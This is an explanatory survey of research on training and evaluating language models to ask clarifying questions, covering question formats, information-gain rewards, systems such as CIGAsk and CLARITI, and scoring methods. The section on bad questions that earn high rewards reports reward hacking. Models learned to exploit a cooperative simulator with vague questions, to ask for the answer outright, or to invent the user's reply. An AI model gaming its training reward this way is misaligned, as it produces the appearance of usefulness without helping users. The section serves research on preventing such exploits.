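*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) tested how well GPT-4 could predict a person's decisions on new cases after interviewing them for up to five minutes. Depending on the group, GPT-4 asked yes/no questions, asked open questions, or showed invented examples for the person to judge. The three topics were which online articles people would like to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a program should accept. The experiment had 388 participants, with 20 to 30 for each combination of topic and method.

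In all three subjects, yes/no questions led to better predictions than descriptions people wrote themselves, although the sample was too small to confirm this for the moral question. Open questions did particularly well for articles, where they significantly beat having people label articles from an existing collection. Li and colleagues report no format that was best in all three.

The yes/no questions weren't fully closed, because people could type any answer. When GPT-4 asked whether to allow subdomains and special characters in email addresses, one participant accepted subdomains and underscores but ruled out plus signs. Yes/no buttons would have lost most of this detail. The result is therefore stronger evidence for asking specific questions than for restricting the answers.

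Handa and colleagues compared open questions with OPEN's questions, which ask people to choose between two articles. About 40 people took part in each version of the test, again answering questions for five minutes. The system then predicted which article each person would prefer in 15 pairs of real *New York Times* articles. The score added up the improvement in accuracy over the conversation, so methods that learned quickly scored higher.

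When a language model made the predictions, open questions did far better than choices between two articles. The best overall result, however, came from choices that OPEN selected by EIG, combined with OPEN's own statistical model of how much each feature matters to the person. That model can't use free-text answers. People in this test found open questions about as demanding as the other methods.

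These results show that the best format depends on how well the system can use the answer. People gave more information in open answers, but OPEN made up for the difference by using closed answers better. Both studies used GPT-4, and a later model might learn more from either kind of answer.

People's descriptions of their own preferences can be unreliable, and a concrete choice can reveal something that a general description leaves out. In the study by Li and colleagues, one participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", and later accepted one that ended in ".edu". When Handa and colleagues had people rank the features of articles by importance, the rankings poorly predicted which articles they chose.

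Neither study compared the same question with and without options, so they can't isolate the effect of the format. A closer test for clarifying questions would be to ask one group "Indoors or outdoors?" and another "Where would you like to sit?", then compare the bookings. Until there is such evidence, the choice can reasonably depend on how completely the system can list the answers. Seating has two obvious answers, so offering them saves typing and loses little. Special requirements are too varied for a short list, so users need some way to add their own. The system should ask about allergies directly, because it could be dangerous if a user forgot to mention one.

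### Combining the formats

Current assistants often mix closed questions with room for a free answer. Anthropic describes one such design in its guide for developers who build agents with its Claude models. When a task could go several ways, Claude can ask one to four questions, each with two to four options. A question can allow several selections, and the options can include visual previews, for example of page layouts. The answers to four questions with four options each can carry at most 8 bits of information if the user picks one option per question, and at most 16 bits if the user can pick any combination.

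Anthropic acknowledges that the options won't always cover what users want. The developer can add an "Other" choice with a text box, or let the user dismiss the questions and type a general reply. Users who want a listed option can still give a short answer, and others can type what they want.

An "Other" choice doesn't remove the influence of the listed options, because people may settle for one that is nearly right. It also helps only if the user realizes that something is missing. An organizer who sees "Indoors", "Outdoors" and "Other" might pick "Indoors" and not think to mention that someone in the group uses a wheelchair, because the question is about seating. They would be more likely to mention it if asked, "Does the restaurant need a nut-free kitchen, step-free access, or anything else?"

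Instead of asking, the system can state what it plans to do and let the user correct it. ChatGPT's deep research feature searches many sources and writes a report. It may ask clarifying questions first, and it then proposes a research plan that the user can edit, according to OpenAI's help page *Deep research in ChatGPT*. Developers who use the underlying models directly get neither step automatically. OpenAI's developer guide *Deep research* explains that these models start work without asking for missing information, and shows how to add a clarification step beforehand.

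A stated plan takes little effort to approve, so people may approve one that is wrong. Barari and colleagues saw this in an experiment with 1,800 people, where a chatbot sorted some of their free-text answers into categories and asked them to confirm the result. People tended to agree with the chatbot, which slightly increased the number of wrong categories left uncorrected.

The choice of default therefore matters. Suppose that 30% of organizers overlook a wrong assumption about the nut allergy and the rest correct it. If the system announces an ordinary restaurant, the expected loss is 0.1 × 0.3 × 20 = 0.6 points. If it announces a nut-free one, the expected loss is 0.9 × 0.3 × 1 = 0.27 points, but 63% of organizers would have to write a correction, compared with 7% for the ordinary restaurant. The nut-free default is better as long as the time and effort of writing a correction are worth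 less than about 0.59 points.

A question can also state a benefit and a downside of each option. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used two-option questions of this kind for everyday decisions, such as whether to install a smart lock yourself or have someone do it. For the restaurant, the system might offer "outdoors, with more space but no shelter from rain" and "indoors, sheltered but noisier". Naming the trade-offs helps users who don't yet have a preference, but the question takes longer to read, and the model decides which benefits and downsides they consider. All the questions in the experiment had this form, so the experiment doesn't show whether naming the trade-offs improved the answers.

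Finally, a system can send several questions together or ask them one at a time. When the answers are unrelated, sending the questions together loses no information. The questions about seating and the allergy yield 1.469 bits in total either way. Sending them together interrupts the user less often, which is especially useful when an agent has to stop work until it gets a reply.

Asking questions one at a time lets the system base each question on the previous answer. For example, once the system knows where the team wants to sit, it may need to ask whether the terrace should be heated if they chose outdoors, or whether the room should be quiet if they chose indoors. This takes two questions, but a single message would need all three, and one would always be irrelevant.

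Baburajan and colleagues report from their earlier research that asking open questions before closed ones changes the answers to the closed ones. Starting with "Tell me what the team needs" lets the organizer answer before any options can influence them, and a direct question about allergies can then catch what they forgot. But describing the dinner first may also affect how they answer the allergy question.

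## How are models trained to ask better questions?

Scoring candidate questions while the user waits takes many extra calls to a language model. A developer can instead do this work in advance by training a model to ask good questions without scoring candidates first. The training needs a reward, a number that rates each question, so the developer's choice of reward in effect defines a good question.

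Most of the systems below use group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. From the same point in a conversation, the model writes several candidate messages. A user simulator typically answers each question, and the developer's formula scores the results. Training then makes the candidates that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

### Rewarding information about the user's goal

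Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, reward a question for how much the answer helps a model predict what the user wants. They can measure this during training because every simulated user has a written goal. They feed the goal to the model one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and record the probability that the model gives to each one. They do this once with the conversation so far, and once with the new question and answer added:

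Reward = average log p(goal token | conversation, question, answer) − average log p(goal token | conversation)

In one example, a customer wants to exchange a pair of sneakers for another size and colour, using a particular gift card. The conversation has already covered the shoes, and the tokens of the customer's goal have an average log probability of −3.265. A question's score is the change in this average, so asking nothing scores zero. Asking the customer to confirm the exchange reveals nothing new and lowers the average to −3.319, a score of −0.054. Asking for the payment method reveals the gift card number and raises the average to −2.615, a score of 0.650. If the logarithms are natural, the payment question raises the typical probability of a goal token from 3.8% to 7.3%.

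If these three options formed a group, their average reward would be 0.20. Training would make the payment question more likely and the confirmation and silence less likely.

The restaurant example shows how this reward relates to expected information gain (EIG). Suppose the reward were the increase in the log probability of the correct hypothesis, in bits, instead of that of a text. For an organizer who wants to sit outdoors and has an allergic guest, the correct hypothesis starts with a probability of 0.05. The answer to the allergy question raises it to 0.5, so the reward is log₂(0.5/0.05) = 3.32 bits. For an organizer without an allergic guest, the probability rises from 0.45 to 0.5, so the reward is 0.152 bits. The average reward over all organizers is 0.1 × 3.32 + 0.9 × 0.152 = 0.469 bits, which equals the question's EIG. Training on real or simulated answers can therefore favour questions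 with high EIG even if nobody lists the hypotheses, although a single reward may be far from the average.

When the reward is based on the probability of a text, every token counts equally. A question that obtains a gift card number could receive a higher reward than one that reveals a "severe nut allergy", because the number can take up more tokens. Like EIG, the reward doesn't account for how much harm a mistake would do.

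Deng and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small model with 1.7 billion parameters, to ask questions on behalf of a separate agent. The tasks came from τ-Bench, a test with simulated customers. They trained the model on 2,676 points in retail conversations, then tested it on 115 new retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. These are the success rates with Qwen3-8B as the agent:

| Source of the questions | Retail | Airline | Questions per task |
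|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 16.5% | 14.3% | 0 |
| Untrained Qwen3-1.7B | 16.5% | 13.3% | 4.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B trained on an LLM judge's scores | 18.3% | 8.0% | 2.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B trained on information | 18.3% | 17.3% | 1.3 |

The gains over asking nothing amount to about two tasks in each area. There was little room for more, since the agent solved only 20% of retail tasks and 16% of airline tasks when the customer gave every detail at the start. Better evidence comes from repeating the test with four other agents. The trained model improved the success of all five agents in both areas, and the average rose from 23.6% to 27.0%. (The paper gives 27.3%, which doesn't match its figures for the individual agents.)

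The trained model may ask too few questions. When Deng and colleagues forced it to ask questions up to a set limit, average success rose above 21% at intermediate limits, then levelled off or fell at higher ones.

### Rewarding information about the correct answer

CIGAsk, which Li and colleagues trained on questions about financial tables, rewards a question for raising the probability of the correct final answer rather than the probability of the user's whole goal. A question earns little for a detail that doesn't help the model answer. When a table covers two years, learning which year the user means makes the correct figure much more probable, so asking about the year earns more than asking why the user wants the figure. This brings the reward closer to the value of information (VoI), although it still doesn't account for how serious a wrong answer would be.

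CIGAsk compares the conversation with the same conversation without the user's reply. Both versions include the question, so a question can't earn credit through its own wording. The probabilities come from a copy of the model that training doesn't change. Li and colleagues argue that the reward would drift if the model in training scored its own questions. When they tried that, the final score fell from 0.795 to 0.607, though they ran each version only once. Deng and colleagues do use the model in training to score its questions, and their reward rose steadily, so the problem may depend on the set-up.

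Besides the information reward, CIGAsk gets a reward for the quality of its final answer. It also gets a bonus for asking about an ambiguous query, and a penalty for not asking about an ambiguous query or for asking about a clear one. The table shows the results when Li and colleagues removed parts of this reward and tested Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 1,952 queries. The scores measure word overlap between the model's answer and the correct answer, from 0 to 1.

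| Rewards in addition to answer quality | Score on all queries | Score after asking | Ambiguous queries that led to a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information and bonus | 0.795 | 0.768 | 87% |
| Bonus only | 0.744 | 0.700 | 76% |
| Information only | 0.736 | 0.733 | 17% |
| Neither | 0.683 | 0.657 | 9% |

The bonus mainly made the model ask more often, and the information reward mainly made its questions more useful. The scores after asking aren't exactly comparable, because each version chose which queries to ask about. Training Qwen2.5-7B only to imitate example conversations produced a model that never asked questions and scored 0.581.

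### Moving the calculation into training

Hartmann and colleagues reward EIG directly. During training, their system lists hypotheses, predicts the answers and calculates the EIG of each question, much as BED-LLM does during a conversation. The trained model then writes questions without this calculation. The reward also includes 5 points for a turn that guesses the target and −1 for each turn that does not, counted over three turns.

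This version of the reward is less noisy than one based on the answer a user happens to give. In the restaurant example, the allergy question would always earn 0.469 bits, instead of 3.32 for some organizers and 0.152 for the rest. But it needs a believable list of hypotheses and, in practice, questions with fixed answers.

Hartmann and colleagues trained models with 7 and 14 billion parameters to play Twenty Questions, using 1,000 targets in 20 categories. They then tested the models on animals and plants, which weren't among those categories. These are the success rates:

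| Model and category | Before training | After training | Untrained model with BED-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, animals | 7.6% | 21.0% | 19.2% |
| 7B, plants | 6.8% | 16.6% | 22.8% |
| 14B, animals | 35.0% | 39.2% | 26.4% |
| 14B, plants | 11.8% | 13.6% | 21.0% |

The trained models ran 25 to 36 times faster than BED-LLM, but were less accurate on plants. BED-LLM did poorly on animals with the 14B model, which conflicts with Choudhury and colleagues' experiments, where it always beat a simple prompt. Hartmann and colleagues used a reimplementation of BED-LLM, which may explain the difference.

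These results don't show how much of the improvement came from EIG. The models trained on the guessing reward alone for the first half of training because they initially made too few guesses, and the 7B model learned to guess earlier. Hartmann and colleagues leave separating the effects of the two rewards to future work.

Mazzaccara, Testoni and Bernardi had already used EIG for training in 2024. As Hartmann and colleagues describe it, they ranked pairs of questions by EIG and trained a model to prefer the better question in each pair. This method needs no live conversations during training, but the pairs stay fixed even as the model's own questions change. A ranking also leaves out the size of the difference in EIG, which could be 0.9 bits or 0.02 bits. Mazzaccara and colleagues tested their model only on Twenty Questions.

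*CLAIM* (Yang, Zhao and Dou, 2026) selects questions for a model to imitate by measuring how much information each one provides. Five language models first answer a request such as "Recommend some coffee shops". The method groups their answers by meaning and calculates the entropy of the groups, which is higher when the answers disagree more. One of the five models also writes three clarifying questions and invents a reply to each. The five models then answer the request again with each question and its reply added in turn, and the question that reduces the entropy most becomes the training example.

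Yang and colleagues first trained a model with 8 billion parameters to imitate about 10,000 examples, including some that called for a direct answer. They then used GRPO to reward it for matching the decisions in the examples. To test the selection step, they compared two versions of the model after the imitation stage, one trained on selected questions and one trained without selection. An LLM judge checked whether each question asked about the same missing detail as a reference question. On the three test sets, the version trained on selected questions matched in 55%, 72% and 62% of cases, compared with 43%, 51% and 45% for the other version. The full system also beat ClariLM, an earlier system trained on about 120,000 examples, on two of the three sets.

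These scores show that the model learned to ask about the expected topics, but they don't show whether the answers led to better results. The selection of questions is also coarse, because five answers can produce only seven different entropy values and each question gets a single invented reply. One model changing its answer could therefore decide which question is selected.

### Rewarding the final result

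A developer can also reward the model for success at the user's actual task. Averaged over many users, the amount a question improves task success is close to its value of information (VoI), so this reward can reflect the consequences of mistakes without a separate estimate of how much information the question provides.

*Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2025) applies this idea. Many chat models learn from comparisons between two replies. If a rater sees only the replies, a direct answer can look better than a question. According to Li and colleagues, the paper's method simulates the turns that would follow and uses them to relabel the comparisons, so a question gets credit for the answer it leads to. They object that the resulting signal is binary, so it doesn't measure how much a question helped.

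The final result of one conversation is also weak evidence of how useful any particular question was. If a system asks about seating, the allergy and the office's street number, and then makes a good booking, the street number question gets as much credit as each of the other two. Luck adds more noise, because a system that asks only about the street number will still guess the right seating half the time, and will then do as well on seating as a system that asked about it. Training needs many conversations to average this out.

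CIGAsk shows how weak a training signal answer quality can be. The 7B model trained on answer quality alone asked about only 9% of ambiguous queries. A 3B version trained on answer quality and the bonus did ask questions, but its subsequent answers scored close to zero. Adding the information reward fixed this.

Evaluating questions can also take a lot of computation. In software engineering, Vijayvargiya and colleagues would have had to run a coding agent for up to 30 steps to evaluate each set of questions, and they couldn't have told from a failure what was wrong with the questions. Instead, they measured in advance which kinds of information help the agent, and rewarded questions that asked for those kinds.

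### Rewarding properties of the question

Vijayvargiya and colleagues sorted the information missing from problem reports into six categories, such as error messages and software versions, and used Shapley values to estimate how much each category matters. A Shapley value is one contributor's share of a joint result, calculated by averaging what that contributor adds over every order in which the contributors could join.

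In an invented example, an agent solves 20% of tasks with neither error messages nor version numbers, 35% with error messages only, 25% with version numbers only, and 45% with both. Error messages add 15 points if they come first and 20 if they come second, so their Shapley value is the average of the two, 17.5 points. Version numbers add 5 points or 10, so their value is 7.5. The two values add up to the full 25-point improvement.

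Vijayvargiya and colleagues calculated a value for each type of information from a statistical model that predicted the agent's success on 700 shortened reports. They scaled these values to add up to 1 and used them as weights in the reward. The weights were 0.340 for error information, 0.184 for implementation details, 0.163 for version and environment, 0.143 for reproduction steps, 0.105 for expected behaviour, and 0.065 for external references.

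The ranking is uncertain because the confidence intervals overlap. Vijayvargiya and colleagues also argue that the weights correct a mismatch, since expected behaviour is the category most often missing but not the most important. This contradicts their own table, which lists error information as most often missing. If the table is right, error information is both the most often missing category and the most important.

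Their trained model, CLARITI, writes a set of questions before the coding agent starts. The reward is the average of four scores:

- the share of questions whose answers aren't already in the report
- the share that don't resemble other questions in the set or questions about other reports
- the share that the complete report can answer
- the average weight of the categories that the questions ask about

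A set that does badly on one score gets zero for that score and every later one. CLARITI started from Qwen3-8B, which first imitated 3,000 examples and then trained with GRPO on 1,000 more reports. The test used 250 reports from other software projects, with GPT-5 playing the user:

| Source of the questions | Tasks solved | Average number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 22.4% | 0 |
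| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| CLARITI before GRPO | 24.2% | 1.5 |
| CLARITI without the answerability score | 24.4% | 2.5 |
| CLARITI without the category weights | 32.0% | 2.2 |
| No questions, complete report | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI solved about as many tasks as GPT-5 while asking 41% fewer questions. Its lead of 1.2 percentage points amounts to only three tasks, too few to show that its questions lead to more solved tasks. CLARITI recovered about three-quarters of the success lost by shortening the reports. It asked for error information in about 26% of its questions, compared with 10% for GPT-5. For example, when a report described unwanted spaces in a PDF, CLARITI first asked for screenshots of the correct and incorrect output, while GPT-5 first asked about software versions.

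Removing the answerability score from the reward cut the success rate by 12.4 points, which suggests that answerability is essential. The reason isn't clear, because the measured share of answerable questions fell only from 37% to 34%. The model before GRPO had a slightly higher share, 38%, but solved hardly more tasks than an agent that asked nothing, so answerability alone doesn't make a set of questions useful.

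*SpeakRL* (Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues, 2025) rewards the model based on an LLM judge's assessment of each question. The judge's criteria include relevance, clarity, specificity, a logical connection to the conversation, and whether the question moves the task forward. The model gets a separate reward for marking its reasoning and its question correctly. Neither reward depends on whether the task succeeds.

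SpeakRL's training data is 25,000 synthetic conversations based on MultiWOZ, a collection of dialogues about tasks such as booking restaurants and trains. Training raised the model's success rate on MultiWOZ tasks from 25.6% to 46.2%, slightly above Claude Sonnet 4's 44.1%. Because the training conversations and the test share a source, this shows improvement on a familiar kind of request. Deng and colleagues compared a model trained on a judge's scores with one trained on the information reward. The judge-trained model did as well on retail tasks, which it had trained on, but much worse on airline tasks. They used a different judge and much less data, so SpeakRL might not have the same weakness.

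### Bad questions that earn high rewards

A model in training will repeat any question that earns a high reward, whether or not it would help a real user. Deng and colleagues saw this in their early experiments. When the model asked something like "Is there any additional information you would like to provide?", their overly cooperative user simulator revealed the next part of its hidden goal. The model soon learned to ask such questions repeatedly because they earned high information rewards, but this failed in more complex situations that called for precise questions.

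Deng and colleagues therefore trained the final model with a strict simulator, which answers specific, relevant questions normally but responds to vague ones with "No, that's all" or "Just do what I asked." They kept the cooperative simulator for the tests.

The strict simulator prevents the shortcut by treating general questions as useless. A model trained with it would learn to avoid asking "Is there anything else the restaurant needs to have?", even though that question can reveal a need the system never listed. Real users probably fall between the two simulators and share some of what they want when asked a general question.

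When the reward depends on the correct answer, a model can cheat even more simply by asking the user for that answer. To prevent this, Li and colleagues tell the user simulator what the user meant but instruct it to act like someone who doesn't know the answer. The simulator must not state figures, must address only the detail in the question, and must reply in under 20 words. If a question is vague, the simulator asks the model to be more specific.

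CIGAsk also sometimes wrote a question together with a plausible answer instead of waiting for the user, or merely restated the query. An invented answer can't increase the information reward, which measures only the effect of the simulator's reply. A fixed penalty for badly formed questions also discourages these failures. They were about twice as common in questions from the version without the bonus for asking at the right time.

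CLARITI uses several scores to keep a model from exploiting any one of them. For example, if a report states that a build fails with exit code 1, the question "What exit code does the build return?" is answerable but useless, so CLARITI applies the redundancy score first. Broad questions about software versions are often answerable and not redundant, but they suit almost any report, so the similarity score discourages them.

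Asking for the whole solution is harder to rule out. Some problem reports explain how to fix the code, and the simulator can see the complete report. In those cases, "Which function should I change, and how?" counts as answerable and belongs to the category with the second-highest weight, even though a real user who could answer it might not need the agent's help.

SpeakRL's criteria have a different gap, because they don't include whether the user can answer the question. For example, a judge could give a high score to "How high are your guests' nut antibody levels?" The question is relevant, clear and specific, and an answer would move the booking forward, but no organizer would know the answer.

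The reward in CLAIM depends on whether language models agree, not on whether they understand the user. Asking "Would you like just the most famous coffee shop?" could make all five models give the same answer if the invented reply is "yes". The question would then score well even if few people want the most famous shop. Hartmann and colleagues' reward calculates the EIG from predicted answers, so a talkative simulator can't inflate it. But the model in training supplies both the hypotheses and the predictions, so its mistakes can make a poor question look informative.

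### Transfer to new tasks and real users

Training on one kind of task has sometimes helped with another. Deng and colleagues' model was trained only on retail conversations, yet across the five agents it improved success by 5.4 points on airline tasks and 1.4 on retail tasks. Hartmann and colleagues' models, trained on Twenty Questions, improved less on MediQ, where a model questions a simulated patient before answering a multiple-choice question. Accuracy rose from 46.7% to 47.6% for the 7B model and from 54.1% to 54.2% for the 14B model.

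It's also unclear whether much larger models would benefit. Apart from SpeakRL, the trained models described here have at most 14 billion parameters. In Twenty Questions, the larger model gained less from training than the smaller one. But Deng and colleagues' method added 3.7 points with a 4B model and 2.4 with a 1.5B model, and CIGAsk improved more at 7B than at 3B.

The success rates in this section come from simulated users, so they don't show how well the trained models would do with people. The closest evidence is a comparison by Yang and colleagues. They had three experts and a group of general users compare CLAIM's responses with those of other models, 100 at a time. In most comparisons, the raters preferred CLAIM more often than the alternative, though its advantage was smaller against larger models. But the raters were judging responses to someone else's request and didn't answer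 the questions themselves.

Real users may also give answers that don't match what they want, and Li and colleagues found that such answers can undermine training. CIGAsk scored 0.795 with GPT-4o as the simulator, 0.783 with a 7B model, and 0.677 with a 3B model. When they checked eight ambiguous cases by hand, the 3B simulator's reply matched the user's hidden intention in only one. In another, the model asked which period the user meant, and the simulator's answer was 2019 when the intention was the first to the second quarter. A good question followed by a wrong answer can earn a negative reward, so a developer who trained on conversations with real people would need a way to tell a bad question from a mistaken reply.

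## How is the quality of a question scored automatically?

The rewards used to train a model are automatic scores of question quality, and researchers need similar scores to compare finished systems. Having people rate every question is slow and expensive, so most comparisons use software instead. The software can compare a question with a reference question, check it against a list of missing information, have a language model grade it, or measure the effect of the answer it gets.

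### Similarity to a reference question

Some test sets pair each incomplete request with one clarifying question that the developers consider right. A program can then score a model by how closely its questions resemble these references. Yang and colleagues did this for CLAIM with an embedding model, which converts a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists:

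Similarity = average of cos(e(question), e(reference))

Here e is the list of numbers, and cos is the cosine of the angle between two lists. The cosine is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have almost nothing in common.

The table shows this score next to the LLM judge's check on whether each question asked about the right missing detail. It compares CLAIM with Llama-3.1-8B, the model that Yang and colleagues trained to produce CLAIM. Similarity is multiplied by 100.

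| Test set | Similarity, Llama | Similarity, CLAIM | Right detail, Llama | Right detail, CLAIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClariLM-test | 50.3 | 69.5 | 25% | 57% |
| IN3 | 56.9 | 72.2 | 31% | 63% |
| CLAMBER | 63.8 | 65.5 | 33% | 64% |

CLAIM asked about the right detail roughly twice as often on all three sets, but on CLAMBER its similarity score was less than two points higher. This is probably because two questions about the same request share a subject and much of their wording, even when they ask for different things. A similarity of 64 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what an irrelevant question would score.

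A similarity score also penalizes a good question if the reference writer didn't think of it. In *Learning and Evaluating Factual Clarification Question Generation Without Examples*, Toles, Huang and Yu (2025) add that comparing wording doesn't measure whether a question obtains useful information or how hard it is to answer.

### A list of what is missing

If researchers create an incomplete request by removing details from a complete one, they know exactly what a system should ask about. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify Before You Draw*, did this with descriptions of machine parts, which a system turns into programs that draw the part. They had a language model delete dimensions or introduce contradictory ones. A judge model then matched the system's questions to the list of problems, and the score combined two fractions:

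Precision = questions that match a listed problem / all questions asked

Recall = listed problems the system asked about / all listed problems

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only if both fractions are high. When a description has no problems, the system scores 1 if it asks nothing and 0 if it asks any question.

F1 can give the same score to a model that asks an unnecessary question and a model that misses a necessary one. In one of their examples, the description of a metal plate gave the radius of its holes as 8 in one place and 10 in another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked which radius was right, but also asked the user to confirm the positions of the holes, which the description already gave. Its precision was 1/2 and its recall was 1, so its F1 was 0.67. In another example, the description of an L-shaped block lacked the thickness and one coordinate of a corner.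 Claude asked only about the corner, so its precision was 1, its recall was 1/2, and its F1 was again 0.67.

The unnecessary question about the plate takes the user a moment to answer, but the missing question about the block left the drawing model to guess the thickness. The resulting shape was about 47 times as far from the correct one as when another system asked both questions. F1 also gives every item on the list the same weight, so a seating preference counts as much as a nut allergy. Developers could weight the items by importance, as Vijayvargiya and colleagues do in CLARITI's reward.

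Scoring is simplest when only one thing is missing. In *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025), each problem lacks exactly one fact, so there is only one right thing to ask for. For example, a problem might require the duration of a journey at 80 km/h but omit the distance. If the model asks one question, precision, recall and F1 are all 1 or all 0, and the average score is the share of problems where it asked for the missing fact. Yang and colleagues cite *QuestBench* as evidence that models able to solve complete problems often can't identify what is missing from incomplete ones.

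### A language model with a rubric

An LLM judge can also use a rubric, a set of written criteria, to grade qualities that a list doesn't cover. *A Tri-Agent Framework for Evaluating and Aligning Question Clarification Capabilities* (Zhao, Pandey and Misra, 2025) tested this on 200 synthetic conversations about supply chains. One copy of Claude 3.5 Sonnet asked the questions, another played the user, and a third graded the conversation. The judge saw the whole transcript and the complete version of the user's request.

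A user might start with "What is the forecast?", which the system can't answer without a date. The product and the warehouse are optional. The judge gave these average scores, each out of 5:

| Criterion | Score |
|---|---|
| Relevance of the questions | 4.48 |
| Clarity and conciseness of the questions | 4.25 |
| Asking about everything that was missing | 4.15 |
| Handling requests that the system doesn't support | 3.75 |

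It also rated 87% of the conversations as ending with a correct version of the request. In some of the failures, the system asked a reasonable question but accepted a vague answer. For example, it asked which month the user meant and accepted "the upcoming summer month", which could be June, July or August. Matching the question against a list would have counted it as correct, but a judge that reads the whole conversation can detect the missing follow-up.

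Average scores above 4 make it hard to distinguish good systems from very good ones. Like SpeakRL's criteria, the rubric doesn't cover whether a real user could answer the question. Fluent wording may also raise scores. The results of *iPrefBench* showed that good marks for wording don't mean an agent asks when it should.

### What happens after the answer

Other tests score a clarifying question by its results. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) introduced DiscoBench, a set of 211 research questions, mostly in Chinese, that take several web searches to answer. Each research question is divided into steps called checkpoints, some of which are ambiguous. For example, one question describes a city as one of the top three for beer festivals. If the list covers the world, the other clues lead to Munich, but if it covers only China, they lead to Harbin. An agent that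 asks which list the user means gets a clue that identifies the right one.

Two rates measure the agent's questions:

Right-question rate = checkpoints where the agent asked the right question / checkpoints where it asked anything

Right-and-advanced rate = checkpoints where it asked the right question and then completed the step / checkpoints where it asked anything

These are results for four of the models, which received no hint that the questions might be ambiguous:

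| Model | Questions per task | Right question | Right question and step completed | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.58 | 92.0% | 88.3% | 39.8% |
| MiMo-v2.5-Pro | 0.60 | 91.1% | 75.0% | 24.2% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 0.61 | 78.6% | 60.7% | 16.1% |
| Qwen3.6-Max | 0.07 | 94.7% | 89.5% | 12.3% |

Qwen3.6-Max had the highest rates of any model for its questions but the lowest share of correct final answers, because it almost never asked. Its rates come from only about 15 questions in the whole test. Both rates leave out the checkpoints where a model should have asked but didn't, so they measure only the quality of the questions it does ask. The same is true of the scores Yang and colleagues report for CLAIM.

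Toles and colleagues measure how much of a deleted fact's value a question recovers. Their test, HotpotQA-FLM, uses trivia questions that require several facts, such as "When was the composer of 'Persian Surgery Dervishes' born?" The context first includes the facts that the composer was Terry Riley and that he was born on June 24, 1935. Toles and colleagues then delete one of these facts, and the model they are testing asks for what is missing. A small language model replies by picking a fact from a list that includes the deleted one and about 39 irrelevant ones. Another small model answers the trivia question with this reply added to the context:

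Recovery = 100 × (score with the reply − score with the fact missing) / (score with all the facts − score with the fact missing)

The scores measure word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. A recovery of 0 means the reply didn't help, and 100 means it helped as much as the deleted fact.

GPT-4o recovered 41.7% and Llama 3 8B recovered 26.9%. A dummy program that only repeated the trivia question recovered 22.5%. Toles and colleagues suspect that the replying model favours facts that share many words with the question. Llama 3's small lead over the dummy program is weak evidence of skill at asking questions.

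Recovery is also an average that includes many examples where a question couldn't have helped. Any reply could improve the final answer in only 27.6% of the 7,404 examples. In others, the answering model may already have learned the deleted fact in training, found the same information elsewhere in the context, or guessed correctly. A good question doesn't raise the score in these cases, so the score is reliable only over many examples.

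### Three restaurant questions under each score

The following calculation is an illustration. It compares three questions from the restaurant example:

- **Seating:** "Would you like to sit indoors or outdoors?"
- **Allergy:** "Does anyone in the group have a severe nut allergy?"
- **Antibodies:** "How high are your guests' nut antibody levels?"

Suppose the reference question is "Do any of your guests have a nut allergy?" This example compares the questions by counting words, which is easy to check by hand, though an embedding model would give different values. When no word repeats within a question, the cosine similarity of two questions is the number of words they share divided by the square root of the product of their lengths. The allergy question has ten words and shares four with the nine-word reference, so it scores 4/√(10 × 9) = 0.42.

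For F1, the missing items are the seating preference and the allergy, and the system asks only one question. The judge's scores are invented. Recovery uses the expected losses from the earlier example: 1.4 points without asking, 0.9 after the seating answer, 0.5 after the allergy answer, and 0 after both.

| Score | Seating | Allergy | Antibodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word similarity to the reference | 0 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
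| F1 against the missing items | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Judge's rating for relevance and clarity | 5 | 5 | 4.5 |
| Recovery, if the user knows about seating and allergies but not antibodies | 36% | 64% | 0% |

Word similarity ranks the antibody question, which no organizer could answer, well above the seating question. This ranking depends on the reference. If the reference were "Would you prefer to sit inside or outside?", the seating question would score 0.63 and the other two would score zero.

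F1 and the judge don't distinguish between the two good questions, and DiscoBench's right-question rate would also count both as right. Only recovery shows that the allergy answer is worth more. In this example, recovery equals the question's value of information (VoI) divided by the expected value of perfect information (EVPI). Unlike the other scores, recovery requires the losses to be correct.

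### How well the scores match human judgment

LLM judges agree with people most clearly when they have something definite to check. Yuan and colleagues' judge only had to compare the system's questions with the listed problems and mark the problems in the corrected description as fully resolved, partly resolved or unresolved. It agreed with human evaluators on more than 96% of 100 synthetic examples. In about two-fifths of the full test set, the description is already complete and the score depends only on whether the system asked anything. If the sample had the same mix and every disagreement fell among the other 60 or so examples, agreement on those would still be about 93%.

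Zhao and colleagues report a correlation of 0.87 between their judge's scores and a human's, based on only 50 conversations rated by one of the authors. The comparison covers one criterion, whether the system asked about everything that was missing. With so few conversations, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.78 to 0.92. The correlation also doesn't show whether the judge is too generous, because a judge that always gave one point more than the human would still correlate perfectly with the human. Zhao and colleagues did not compare the ratings for relevance and clarity, which are more subjective, with a human's.

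Siro, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-CQ*, replace the single judge with a panel. Their method, CrowdLLM, prompts several language models in different ways and at different temperatures (which control how random the output is) to imitate a varied group of raters. They compared the panel with crowdworkers who had rated the same kinds of qualities, and report strong agreement within the panel and a high correlation with the human ratings. These results support automatic judging of open-ended qualities better than one author's ratings of one criterion do. But agreement within the panel is weaker evidence than agreement with people, because language models can share preferences, such as for polished wording.

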